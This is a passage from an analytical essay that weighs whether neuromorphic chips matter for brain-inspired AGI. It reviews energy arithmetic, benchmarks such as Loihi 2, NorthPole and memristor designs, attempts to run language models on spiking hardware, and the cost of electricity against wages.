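The event-driven chip therefore uses less energy only if f is below e_m/e_s. Suppose a delivery uses five times as much energy as a multiplication. The event-driven chip then uses a tenth as much energy as the other chip when 2% of the units are active, the same amount at 20%, and two and a half times as much at 50%. A spiking network may also need many time steps to produce one answer, and the spikes from all of them count toward the energy used.

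The fly simulation gives real measurements, though of speed and not of energy. Wang and colleagues made all the neurons fire at random at a chosen average rate, then measured how long it took to simulate one second of activity. They compared 12 Loihi 2 chips with Brian 2, a simulator that runs on conventional computers:

| Spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Loihi 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
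| 0.5 | 10.13 s | 0.096 s | 106 times |
| 5 | 10.66 s | 0.757 s | 14 times |
| 10 | 11.49 s | 1.414 s | 8 times |
| 40 | 13.99 s | 4.800 s | 3 times |

Brian 2 takes almost as long to simulate a quiet network as a busy one, while Loihi 2's time grows nearly in proportion to the number of spikes. These are Loihi 2's better results because it used one-millisecond steps. With 0.1-millisecond steps, it was about 54 times faster than Brian 2 at the lowest rate. The comparison didn't include a GPU.

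Chips can benefit from inactive neurons without using all-or-nothing spikes. Fellous and colleagues suggest sending packets that carry numbers several bits long, which would make it easier to run ordinary AI models. But they warn that unpredictable memory access is inefficient for chips that rely on DRAM, the cheap memory in most computers. For those chips, the best compromise may still be to update a network layer by layer on a regular schedule, much as conventional AI chips already do.

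### Analog circuits and memristors

Loihi 2 does its arithmetic digitally, but other neuromorphic chips use analog circuits for some of their computation. In an analog chip, a capacitor can represent a neuron's membrane. Incoming current charges the capacitor and the charge leaks away, so its voltage rises and falls much like a neuron's, and no processor has to calculate it.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, explain that analog circuits can do such jobs with far fewer transistors than digital ones. But supposedly identical analog components differ slightly, and their behaviour drifts. Designers usually keep the spikes between neurons digital because they must arrive intact.

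A third design uses memristors, components that engineers can set to different electrical conductances and that keep their setting without power. In one type, phase-change memory, a pulse of heat switches a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts badly. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid and use each conductance G as the strength of one connection. By Ohm's law, a voltage V drives a current of G × V through a memristor, and currents that meet on the same wire add up:

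I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

With conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamps. The grid has multiplied and added without moving the stored numbers. Ordinary neural networks spend most of their time on this calculation, so a memristor chip can be useful without spikes or sparse activity. But conductances vary from one memristor to the next, and converting signals between analog and digital form uses energy.

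Katti and colleagues compare several neuromorphic chips with Nvidia's H100, a GPU that AI companies use in data centres:

| Chip | Design | Power | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital | 2.26 W | 33.9 | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | 0.72 W | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| HERMES, high precision | Phase-change memristors | 6.49 W | 16.1 | 2.48 |
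| HERMES, low precision | Phase-change memristors | 6.49 W | 63.1 | 9.76 |
| H100 | Conventional GPU | 700 W | 3,958 | 5.65 |

The neuromorphic chips use so little power mostly because they are small. Per operation, Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the GPU, SpiNNaker2 is slightly more efficient, and HERMES is less efficient when it has to compute precisely. When a digital neuromorphic chip saves far more energy than this on a particular task, the most likely reason is that it skips most of the operations.

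### Reviews, benchmarks and products

Byrnes's phrase "low-power sensors" is ambiguous. If he meant that most researchers build sensors, he was almost certainly wrong. Event cameras are neuromorphic sensors, as was the silicon retina that Caltech researchers built early in the field's history, but most of the well-known chips are processors. He may have meant that researchers mostly want to process sensor signals near their source using very little power, which is harder to check.

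In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) write that designers often target applications with tight limits on size, weight and power, such as smartwatches that monitor health and drones for remote sensing. The review also covers scientific computing and neuroscience, but it is mainly about how to build much larger systems, some of them in data centres. It doesn't count papers by application, so it doesn't show what most researchers work on.

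Kudithipudi and colleagues also admit that users have had trouble finding applications in which the chips have a clear advantage. They contrast this with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because theorists had shown that a quantum computer could factor large numbers far more efficiently than a conventional one. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable result for an important problem. Sensor processing may be prominent partly because the chips' advantage there is easy to demonstrate.

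Katti and colleagues come closer to Byrnes. They think the most promising near-term uses are real-time, low-power jobs in small devices, sensors and robots, with the networks trained beforehand on conventional hardware, and that data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside their GPUs soon. But they are judging what is likely to succeed first. Much of their review is about new kinds of memory that might reduce the energy use of AI in general, which is evidence that researchers have broader aims.

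The workshop report by Fellous and colleagues fits the observation less well. When asked which markets could drive the field, the participants listed AI accelerators, implantable medical devices and simulations of brain wiring. Their wish list for the next five years includes wearable devices such as smart glasses and health monitors.

Today's chips are limited to small recognition tasks because they rely on SRAM, a fast type of memory that fits beside the processing circuits but costs more than 20 times as much per bit as DRAM. A model with billions of connections needs far more memory than a network that recognises a few spoken words.

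*NeuroBench* (2023), a shared set of tests developed by a large group of researchers, also suggests what neuromorphic chips are used for. Its six main tasks are learning new spoken keywords from a few examples, detecting objects in event-camera footage, predicting a monkey's movements from its brain activity, identifying a type of place from its sounds, predicting a chaotic mathematical function, and solving an optimisation problem.

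Four of the six tasks therefore start with sensor signals, counting electrodes in a monkey's brain as sensors, and none involves general reasoning. But the tasks may exaggerate the field's interest in sensing, because some of its other goals are hard to test. Kudithipudi and colleagues mention lifelong learning, which is hard to break down into a series of increasingly difficult tests.

Commercial products also tend to be for sensing. Prophesee sells event cameras, and SynSense makes a chip called Speck that combines an event camera with a spiking processor. Innatera's Pulsar is for devices with always-on sensors, such as ones that listen for a particular sound. SpiNNcloud, which sells the much larger SpiNNaker2 machines, is an exception. Products reflect what customers will pay for more than what university researchers study.

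Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* lists sensing, robotics, healthcare and large-scale AI as areas where people already use neuromorphic technology. It highlights projects including a chip that recognises smells, a robot with artificial skin and custom AI models for telecommunications. But the large gains it reports in efficiency and speed are for small "edge" workloads, which run on the device itself instead of in a data centre.

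### Emotions, brain scans and robots

Some recent projects are good examples of low-power sensing, while others only resemble it. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (November 2026) describes a system that the Beijing Institute of Technology developed to recognise emotions from an EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers hope to put it in battery-powered wearable devices.

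The system measures how irregular the signal is in different frequency bands and short time windows, then discards features that seem uninformative. It converts the rest into spikes, and stronger features produce earlier spikes. Each neuron fires at most once per classification, so the network uses a timing code like the ones Maass studied.

One classification took 18 microseconds and used 2.66 microjoules, 97.5% less energy than EEGNet, a standard network for such recordings. The system reached up to 96.85% accuracy on one of five collections of recordings. Despite the article's title, the researchers tested it on an FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose circuits engineers can rewire, rather than on a chip made for the task.

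Spikes probably account for only part of the fortyfold drop in energy. The neurons' average firing rate was about 35%, which isn't very sparse, and the researchers estimated that the design halved the computing compared with a dense network. That can't by itself explain the drop. The simplified input and the circuit design presumably contributed a good deal.

A memristor chip described in *Science* in July 2026 is harder to fit into Byrnes's category. Its developers, at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used it to reconstruct the folded surface of the cortex. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that it can do this in less than half a second. The team says this is 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100.

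The A100 was already six years old and is a general-purpose processor, so other specialised chips are a fairer comparison. Kira reports for the Chinese news service ECNS that the chip's lead over dedicated accelerators is 3.82 to 36.27 times, and that each step of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds.

The chip's developers hope it will help surgeons find their way during operations and help doctors screen for Alzheimer's disease. In both uses, speed matters at least as much as power. The chip's task is to work out the shape of a brain, which doesn't require thinking like a brain, although newspapers called the chip "brain-mimicking".

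Robots fit the observation much better, because they must react quickly to a stream of sensor signals while running on a battery. Katti and colleagues mention an insect-sized drone in which a Loihi chip handled everything from vision to flight control, and a SpiNNaker system that recognised routes through vegetation using a method based on how ants navigate.

Wei (2026), in *WRC2026*, reports that a panel at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 distinguished between a robot's basic movement, its fast reactions to what it senses, and its slower reasoning. Li Zhaoshi, who heads AI research at the GPU company MetaX, thought neuromorphic chips could help with movement and fast reactions. He expected conventional digital chips to remain better at reasoning, which takes dense computation.

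Wei's report uses the example of touch sensors in a robot's finger, whose readings stay the same most of the time, though a conventional processor keeps checking them. Alois Knoll, the roboticist chairing the discussion, concluded that neuromorphic computing should probably start near the sensors. Another panellist guessed that the chips would reach acceptable cost and performance in three to five years, but that the software would take longer.

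Several panellists worked for companies that make conventional chips, so they had a commercial interest in keeping the reasoning on those chips. Dividing the work this way still makes technical sense, because event-driven chips lose their advantage when most of their units are active.

### Simulating brains

Brain simulation is the biggest exception to Byrnes's observation, and for some researchers it was the original purpose. Steve Furber, who helped design the first Arm processor, said on Arm's podcast that he became fascinated by the differences between computers and brains because computers had become much faster but still couldn't do things people find easy. This led him to the SpiNNaker project. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, a partly analog system developed in Heidelberg, were part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which explicitly aimed to simulate networks on the scale of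 a brain.

*Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2021) compared the first Loihi chip with BMTK, a conventional brain simulator. It reported that Loihi closely reproduced the simulator's voltages and ran small networks almost a thousand times faster. But real brains have much less regular wiring than the networks people had usually tested, so nobody knew whether the chips could handle that wiring.

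Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States answered that question for the fly. The fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which they merged into 15 million connections. Some neurons have more than 10,000 incoming connections, but TrueNorth, an earlier IBM chip, allowed only 256 inputs per neuron.

To make the fly's brain fit, the researchers compressed the lists of connections and wrote a program that spread the neurons over the cores according to how much memory their connections needed. The brain took up 12 chips, with an average of about 11,500 neurons on each. Sandia News' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* says the laboratory's largest Loihi 2 machine can hold 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips, or about a million per chip. With the fly's realistic wiring, each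 chip therefore held about one-ninetieth of that number.

In one test, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. Activity spread to a few hundred others, around 0.3% of the brain. Loihi 2 simulated one second of this activity in about 12 milliseconds, while Brian 2 took about 4.4 seconds. The firing rates mostly agreed, and the researchers traced the differences to simplifications such as limiting the strength of the strongest connections.

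Few workloads suit the hardware better than this simulation. But it preserves each neuron, its connections and its firing times, all of which Byrnes's definition allows a designer to leave out. It doesn't show which of these details matter, or what algorithm the fly uses to decide whether to eat. The connection strengths never change, so the simulated fly can't learn.

Simulations could still help people discover algorithms. In a statement included by Fellous and colleagues, Brad Aimone of the Sandia team argues that it used to be too easy to find justification in the brain for almost any theory of cognition. He thinks complete connectomes, better recordings and brain-scale machines will let researchers rule out bad theories. If he is right, neuromorphic hardware might contribute to brain-inspired AGI as a research tool, even if the AGI itself ran on conventional chips.

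The workshop's wish list includes a neuromorphic copy of a fully mapped mouse brain within five years, a monkey brain within ten and a human brain after twenty or more. Its compilers warn that the five-year goals may be too optimistic, but suspect that the longer-term ones are too cautious. A copy of the human brain would be closer to whole brain emulation than to the machine Byrnes has in mind.

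### Optimisation and heat flow

Some researchers use spiking chips for calculations unrelated to sensors or brains. One example is the optimisation task in *NeuroBench*, quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), which involves choosing a 0 or 1 for each variable to make a sum of their products as small as possible.

Suppose three jobs need doing, but the second one clashes with both of the others. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 for the jobs someone accepts and 0 for those they turn down. They can then look for the smallest value of

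−x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃

Each accepted job lowers the total by 1 and each clash raises it by 2. Accepting the first and third jobs gives the lowest total, −2. A spiking chip can assign a neuron to each job and let the neurons for clashing jobs inhibit each other until the network settles on an answer. A person can solve this at a glance with three jobs, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every job added.

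Intel says boards of Loihi 2 chips can handle such problems with up to eight million variables. Handling problems that large doesn't guarantee good answers, and a conventional program might find better ones in the same time.

Sandia also uses a SpiNNaker2 machine to calculate how heat flows through objects of different shapes and materials. The method follows many simulated particles moving at random, and where they gather indicates where the heat goes. Sandia News connects this work to vehicle design, turbulence and chemical reactions.

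Neuromorphic chips are attractive partly because they could save energy. In Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain*, Aimone estimates that a billion-neuron Loihi system could match a 20-kilowatt supercomputer on some calculations while using as little as 200 watts. This is his expectation for favourable cases, not a measurement. The example does show that a machine can use little power for its job and still be far too large for a sensor.

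### Byrnes's observation in 2020 and now

By 2020, Intel had connected 768 Loihi chips in a system called Pohoiki Springs, which researchers used to search a dataset for the items most similar to a given one. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS had been simulating networks of neurons for years. James (2020) wrote about chips for AGI, but noted that people trying to build AGI mostly wrote software for traditional digital computers.

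Byrnes's observation was therefore probably too narrow, even then, as a claim about what most researchers did. It is impossible to confirm what most of them did from a handful of projects, but processors, brain simulation and new materials made up too much of the field to count as minor exceptions. The observation was much better as a rough guide to where the chips seemed likely to be useful first.

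It is still a good guide in that sense, since the 2026 review, the robotics panel and most of the *NeuroBench* tasks all point towards small, low-power systems that work close to a sensor. It has become a less accurate description of the field's ambitions now that researchers talk about putting neuromorphic chips in data centres and simulating a mouse's brain.

However, whether the field is trying to build AGI matters more to Byrnes's forecast than whether it works on sensors. With a few exceptions, such as Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, the projects described here don't seem to be trying to build AGI. Of the rest, the whole-brain simulations come closest, but their main purposes are neuroscience and medicine.

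## Attempts to run large AI models on neuromorphic chips

Byrnes's forecast would look much weaker if neuromorphic chips could run the kind of AI that companies hope to turn into AGI. For most of those companies, that means large language models, which seem a poor match for the chips because they are huge and most of their units are active for every word. Several groups have still tried to run them on neuromorphic chips, and the best-documented attempt uses Intel's Loihi 2.

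### A language model without matrix multiplication

Running a transformer mostly means multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. GPUs do this very well, which helps explain why networks that rely on it became so successful. In *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues designed a language model that doesn't use matrix multiplication.

They first changed the weights, or connection strengths. In an ordinary network, a weight might be 0.73, and the computer multiplies it by the incoming signal. The new model is "ternary", meaning every weight is −1, 0 or +1, so the computer only has to add, skip or subtract. If a unit receives the signals 5, 3 and 2 through weights of +1, 0 and −1, its total is 5 − 2 = 3. About 35% of the weights in the smallest model are zero, and an event-driven chip can skip them.

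Ternary weights can't remove the matrix multiplication in attention, because attention compares words with each other and both sides of the comparison change with the text. The researchers tried rounding the queries and keys to three values as well, but the model then failed to learn. They replaced attention with a recurrence, a memory that the model updates after each word:

h_t = f_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) ⊙ c_t

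Here h is the memory, a list of 1,024 numbers in each layer of the smallest model, and c is the new content. The gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If one entry of the memory is 10, its new content is 20 and its gate is 0.9, the entry becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The model still multiplies, but each of these steps needs only about a thousand multiplications, while a full matrix would need about a million.

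This suits Loihi 2 because each entry depends only on its own previous value and its new input. The chip can assign an entry to one of its neurons, which keeps the value in local memory. The update resembles that of the leaky neuron described earlier, whose voltage also combines a fading old value with new input. But the chip's neurons send each other 16-bit numbers instead of all-or-nothing spikes.

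The memory also stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer stores something for every earlier word. But a fixed-size memory can't hold everything, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent language models have known difficulties with long texts and with retrieving details from them.

The models performed nearly as well as transformers trained on the same amount of text. On six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about a third, the largest version (2.7 billion parameters) averaged 49.9%, compared with 50.7% for the transformer. The 370-million-parameter version averaged 40.3%, compared with 41.1%. Zhu and colleagues project that their design would overtake the transformer with roughly as much training as Meta's Llama 3 8B received, but they base this on only three model sizes.

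### Measurements, estimates and the choice of baseline

In March 2025, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues published the first results from the chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted the 370-million-parameter version and reported up to three times the throughput of transformers on a small GPU, with half the energy. They described the results as preliminary.

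The researchers first ran one of the model's 24 layers on a single chip, measured how long it took, and multiplied by 24. To estimate the power, they assumed only one chip would be busy at a time while the others idled, since each layer has to wait for the one before it. They then put all 24 layers on 24 chips and measured the power directly. The full system was slower than the estimate and used almost seven times as much energy per token (a word or part of a word).

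In July 2025, a revised version of Zhu and colleagues' paper gave much better figures, 59.4 tokens a second and 70.8 millijoules per token. These are the single-chip estimates with a 20% penalty for communication between chips, since 71.3 ÷ 1.2 = 59.4 and 59 × 1.2 = 70.8. The table compares them with two transformers generating text on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer:

| System | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Basis |
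|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, one chip | 71.3 | 59 | One layer measured, the rest estimated |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 41.5 | 405 | All layers running, power measured |
| Loihi 2, revised | 59.4 | 70.8 | One-chip estimate with a 20% penalty |
| Jetson, Alireo-400M | 14.3 | 723 | Measured |
| Jetson, Qwen2-500M | 13.4 | 791 | Measured |

Multiplying the speed by the energy per token gives a power of about 17 watts for the 24-chip measurement and 4.2 watts for the revised estimate. The 20% penalty comes from real tests on up to 24 chips, and Abreu and colleagues expected further work to bring the whole system's energy use close to the estimate. But the tenfold energy saving in the revised paper is still a projection, although *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, a paper from April 2026, describes it as already achieved.

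The Loihi 2 figures all exclude the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Including them would raise the total from 24 chips to 31, though the researchers expected little effect on speed.

Abreu and colleagues chose the Jetson because it is a modern device for low-power uses, with a maximum of 15 watts. That makes it a fair comparison for chips that might go into a robot, but it didn't support the software their own model needed. They ran transformers on it instead, so their comparison changed both the chip and the model. The transformers also used 16-bit numbers throughout, which take more memory and energy than ternary weights.

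The models weren't equally good either. Qwen2 averaged 51.1% on the six tests, while Abreu and colleagues measured 39.6% for the unmodified version of their own model. Alireo was trained on Italian text, so they didn't give it an English score. A fairer comparison would use a model on the Jetson that was as weak as the one on Loihi 2, which would probably be smaller than Qwen2.

The researchers also ran their own model on an H100 GPU. When generating text for one user, the H100 produced about 13 tokens a second and used about 10 joules for each, roughly 25 times as much energy as the 24 Loihi 2 chips. But when it read a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it used only 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. The GPU was about 10,000 times more efficient per token when reading the prompt because it could process thousands of tokens at once. Loihi 2's advantage over the H100 is therefore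 largest when generating text for a single user, one token at a time.

The model is tiny by current AI standards. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4, from 2023, at over a trillion parameters, which is at least 2,700 times as many. If the number of chips grew in proportion to the parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 65,000 Loihi 2 chips. The SpikingBrain models, which are much larger than this one, ran on GPUs.

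Some of the savings don't depend on neuromorphic hardware. When Zhu and colleagues simulated a version with 13 billion parameters on a GPU, using random weights, it needed 4.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 48.5 for a transformer. They took their ternary layers from BitNet, an earlier language model for conventional chips.

### Sparse activity and equal accuracy

A later project tried to make the same model suit the chip better. In the original, most of the numbers that units pass to each other aren't zero, so the chip still has to process them. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, added a filter in front of each set of connections:

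x_sparse = sign(x) × max(|x| − Δ, 0)

With a threshold Δ of 0.5, a signal of 0.3 becomes 0, 1.2 becomes 0.7 and −0.8 becomes −0.3. Weak signals disappear while strong ones survive in either direction. The model learns a separate threshold for each set of connections, and a penalty during training encourages it to send more zeros. A stronger penalty lets the chip skip more of the arithmetic but makes the model worse:

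| Version of the model | Arithmetic skipped | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million parameters, no penalty | 10.9% | 41.9% |
| 370 million, moderate penalty | 64.3% | 41.2% |
| 370 million, strong penalty | 76.2% | 39.7% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, no penalty | 12.1% | 50.6% |
| 2.7 billion, moderate penalty | 61.5% | 48.5% |

Guessing would score about 31% on these tests, so the strong penalty removes about a fifth of the smaller model's lead over guessing. Richter and colleagues nonetheless consider the losses small.

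The researchers estimated the sparsest model's speed and energy use on Loihi 2 from the earlier results for the ordinary version, without running any of the sparse models on it. They started from the measured 41.5 tokens a second and 405 millijoules per token, not the better figures in the revised paper, although two of them had worked on both earlier papers. They assumed that skipping four-fifths of the arithmetic makes the chip five times faster, and that sending fewer numbers between chips speeds it up by another 7%. This gives 224 tokens a second and 75 millijoules per token.

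The sparse model would therefore use slightly more energy than Zhu and colleagues had claimed for the ordinary one. The most striking number in the 2026 paper, a 37-fold gain in speed, also comes from a narrow comparison between the projected speed and that of Qwen2 reading a 500-token prompt on the Jetson. For a 4,000-token prompt, the gain is about ninefold.

Spiking networks can use less energy than ordinary ones because a spike lets a chip add a weight without multiplying it, and addition takes less energy than multiplication. But moving data also takes energy, as do the extra time steps that spiking networks often need. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2024 analysis by Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong, accounted for both. It found that the spiking version of a standard image-recognition network, using six time steps, saved energy on most chip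 designs at comparable accuracy only if at least 93% of its neurons were silent at each step.

Under that limit, the average neuron can fire at most about 0.42 times per image (7% of six steps). The limit would differ for another network or chip, and it is easier to meet when the input is sparse, as with an event camera. But it shows how a spiking network can use less energy for arithmetic and still use more energy overall.

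*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) makes an unusually careful comparison of energy use between a partly neuromorphic language model and ordinary models, though its neuromorphic model ran on the processor of a small conventional computer. The ordinary models ran on the same computer, and every model read and wrote the same number of tokens. The researchers warned that equal token counts did not mean equal text quality.

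### Tianjic, Hala Point, NorthPole and Darwin Monkey

In 2019, a team led by Tsinghua University described its Tianjic chip in *Nature* as a step towards AGI. The researchers argued that AGI would need to combine ideas from computer science and neuroscience, so they built a chip that could run both ordinary and spiking neural networks.

The Tianjic chip had about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections. In its best-known demonstration, one chip controlled a bicycle that balanced by itself, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. This showed that different kinds of neural network could work together on one small chip. But each network did a narrow job, and a conventional computer could have run them all, so the demonstration isn't much evidence that AGI needs such a chip.

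Intel announced Hala Point, Sandia's largest Loihi 2 machine, in 2024 as a research prototype the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl's brain, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel said the machine would support research into future brain-inspired AI and help make AI more sustainable.

Intel also said that Hala Point could run conventional deep networks at 15 trillion operations per joule, matching or beating systems built on GPUs. According to a footnote, the test network had 14,784 layers of equal size and received random noise as input. Engineers had removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only about 10% of its neurons were active. The network would still have had around 6 billion connections, so this was a serious test of the hardware's capacity, but it did not show whether the machine could do useful work at that scale.

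IBM's NorthPole runs much larger language models, but it may not be neuromorphic. Unlike IBM's earlier chip TrueNorth, it doesn't use spikes. It resembles the brain mainly in that each of its 256 cores has its own memory beside its computing circuits. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) calls it a neural inference accelerator, meaning a chip for running trained networks.

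DeBole and colleagues put 288 NorthPole cards in a rack that uses 30 kilowatts. The rack can run three copies of an IBM language model with 8 billion parameters. Each copy serves 28 users at once, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. At full use, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second and uses roughly one joule per token. The model has more than 20 times as many parameters as the one on Loihi 2.

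Whether NorthPole counts as neuromorphic therefore makes a large difference. Richter and colleagues call Zhu's model the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, although the published Loihi 2 measurements are for the 370-million-parameter version. If NorthPole counts, the field had passed a billion parameters by 2025. But NorthPole is also close to the kind of chip Byrnes expects to run AGI, a specialised digital processor without spikes, so treating its success as evidence against his forecast requires a broader meaning of "neuromorphic" than he probably had in mind.

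Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey in August 2025. The machine has more than 2 billion spiking neurons on 960 chips and typically uses about 2,000 watts. Its developers compared its neuron count to that of a macaque's brain. They presented it as both a foundation for AI and a tool for neuroscientists, and said it had run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on tasks such as reasoning and mathematics.

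This might be the most direct evidence that a large spiking machine can run modern AI, but judging it would require the model's size, speed and accuracy, and results for the same model on GPUs. The neuron count is a poor substitute because neurons on a chip are far simpler than a macaque's, and a language model uses them completely differently.

### Memory, batching and software

Memory is probably the biggest obstacle to running larger models. NorthPole and Loihi 2 keep all of a model's weights on the chip, where moving them uses little energy. But on-chip memory is usually SRAM, which needs six transistors for every bit. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) points out in *More than MACs* that SRAM cells have barely shrunk in recent generations of chips.

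A NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 but takes 84 NorthPole cards. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. Adding cards works in principle, but the hardware could easily cost more than it saves in electricity.

Batching makes it harder for neuromorphic chips to compete in data centres. A GPU spends much of its energy fetching weights from memory. If 50 people are using the same model, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of b requests as roughly

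E(b) = m + k/b

where k is the energy that the requests share and m is the extra energy for each one. If k were 5 joules and m were 0.1, a single request would use 5.1 joules per token, while each of 50 requests together would use 0.2. Larger batches also make users wait longer, so companies can't increase them indefinitely.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured this effect on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and found it especially strong for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models use a large fixed amount of energy when there are few requests, but batching removes much of their disadvantage.

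The single-user tests on the H100 are therefore a poor guide to how efficiently a busy data centre would run the same model. Loihi 2 has less to gain from sharing weights, because it doesn't have to fetch them from distant memory. When the Loihi 2 system generates text for one person, however, 23 of its 24 chips are idle at any moment. Using them for other people's requests could make it more efficient, but the text-generation measurements didn't include this.

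Programming the chips is also harder. A GPU can compute the S-shaped sigmoid curve with a single command, but on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to approximate it by drawing straight lines between eight stored values. They also had to add an extra neuron whenever a calculation needed the sum of a whole layer, because each neuron can access only its own state. Katti and colleagues say that software tools for spiking networks are still immature and that the networks are hard to train.

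Most training takes place on conventional hardware. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on GPUs using gradient descent, and NorthPole is designed only to run finished models. Training requires far more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store intermediate results until it has calculated how to change each weight. So a company that planned to run its first AGI on neuromorphic chips would probably still need GPUs to train it.

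In their April 2026 review, Katti and colleagues are doubtful about using neuromorphic chips in data centres because the field lacks large-scale hardware, suitable software and the ability to handle large batches. NorthPole is a partial exception, since IBM designed its rack for existing data centres, but the company describes it as a research prototype.

### Learning on the chip

Neuromorphic research may matter more to AGI for how its chips learn than for how they run finished models. If engineers simply train a finished network on new material, it often loses some of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An AGI that could run a company for years would presumably have to avoid this.

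Intel hopes that language models will one day learn continuously on systems like Hala Point, which could save gigawatt-hours by making regular retraining unnecessary. According to Katti and colleagues, Loihi and SpiNNaker can train networks on the chip, but most neuromorphic processors can't.

Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic researchers should concentrate on problems like this one. Companies already work very hard to make multiplication and addition more efficient, so brain-inspired research is unlikely to add much there. He sees better opportunities in new ways for systems to learn during use and in cheap, dense memory close to the computing circuits. If these succeeded, they could allow new kinds of AI to work outside data centres.

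The most impressive experiment so far is small. In 2025, Elvin Hajizada and colleagues, several of them from Intel, taught a spiking network on Loihi 2 to recognise household objects from a few examples. A pretrained conventional network first reduced each image to a list of features. The spiking network then stored typical sets of features, called prototypes, for each object.

When the network recognises an object correctly, it moves the matching prototype slightly towards the new example, and when it makes a mistake, it moves the prototype away. If nothing matches, it adds a neuron for a new prototype. Prototypes that have proved reliable change more slowly, which protects old knowledge. The network was about as accurate as methods that avoid forgetting by storing old examples and retraining on them.

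Hajizada and colleagues reported that each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules. The best alternative on a small GPU took 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules, over 5,000 times as much energy. However, the GPU was running a different learning method, so part of the gain may come from the algorithm.

The algorithm doesn't need a neuromorphic chip. Hajizada and two colleagues had already published a version of it in 2024 and tested it in ordinary software. Storing prototypes and moving them around is easy to program, and the GPU might well have done better with the same method. The chip made this kind of learning efficient, which would be valuable in a robot, but it didn't give the network an ability that conventional hardware lacks.

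Learning to recognise a new cup is also much easier than learning a new profession. The features came from a network whose weights were fixed, and the Loihi 2 network only had to learn names for them. Nobody has shown that the method would let a large model acquire new concepts and reason with them for years. If someone found one that did, the obvious first step would be to try it on GPUs, where large models already run.

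Continual learning could still change which hardware is cheapest. Batching saves energy because everyone's requests use the same weights. If every copy of an AGI learned from its own experience and changed most of its weights, a GPU would have to fetch different weights for each copy and would lose much of that benefit. A chip that kept each copy's weights beside its computing circuits would be more attractive, if engineers could fit enough memory on it. But if each copy needed only a small set of changes to a shared model, batching would still save most of the energy.

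## Whether AGI would need the brain's energy efficiency

Neuromorphic hardware could matter a great deal if AGI were impractical without the brain's energy efficiency. Byrnes thinks AGI could waste a lot of electricity and still be worth running, because electricity is cheap compared with human labour. His argument is a short calculation, and a reader of his blog found a mistake in the first version.

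### The electricity bill

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.02 kilowatts. Suppose a machine can do a person's work but draws k times as much power, and electricity costs p dollars per kilowatt-hour. Then

cost per hour = 0.02 × k × p

If k is 1,000 and p is $0.10, the electricity costs $2 an hour. Byrnes compares this with the minimum wage in Massachusetts, which was $14.25 an hour at the time.

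His original figure was much higher. He guessed in the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as the minimum wage, and he used the same figure in an early version of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*. A reader pointed out that 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour even at a cheap 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

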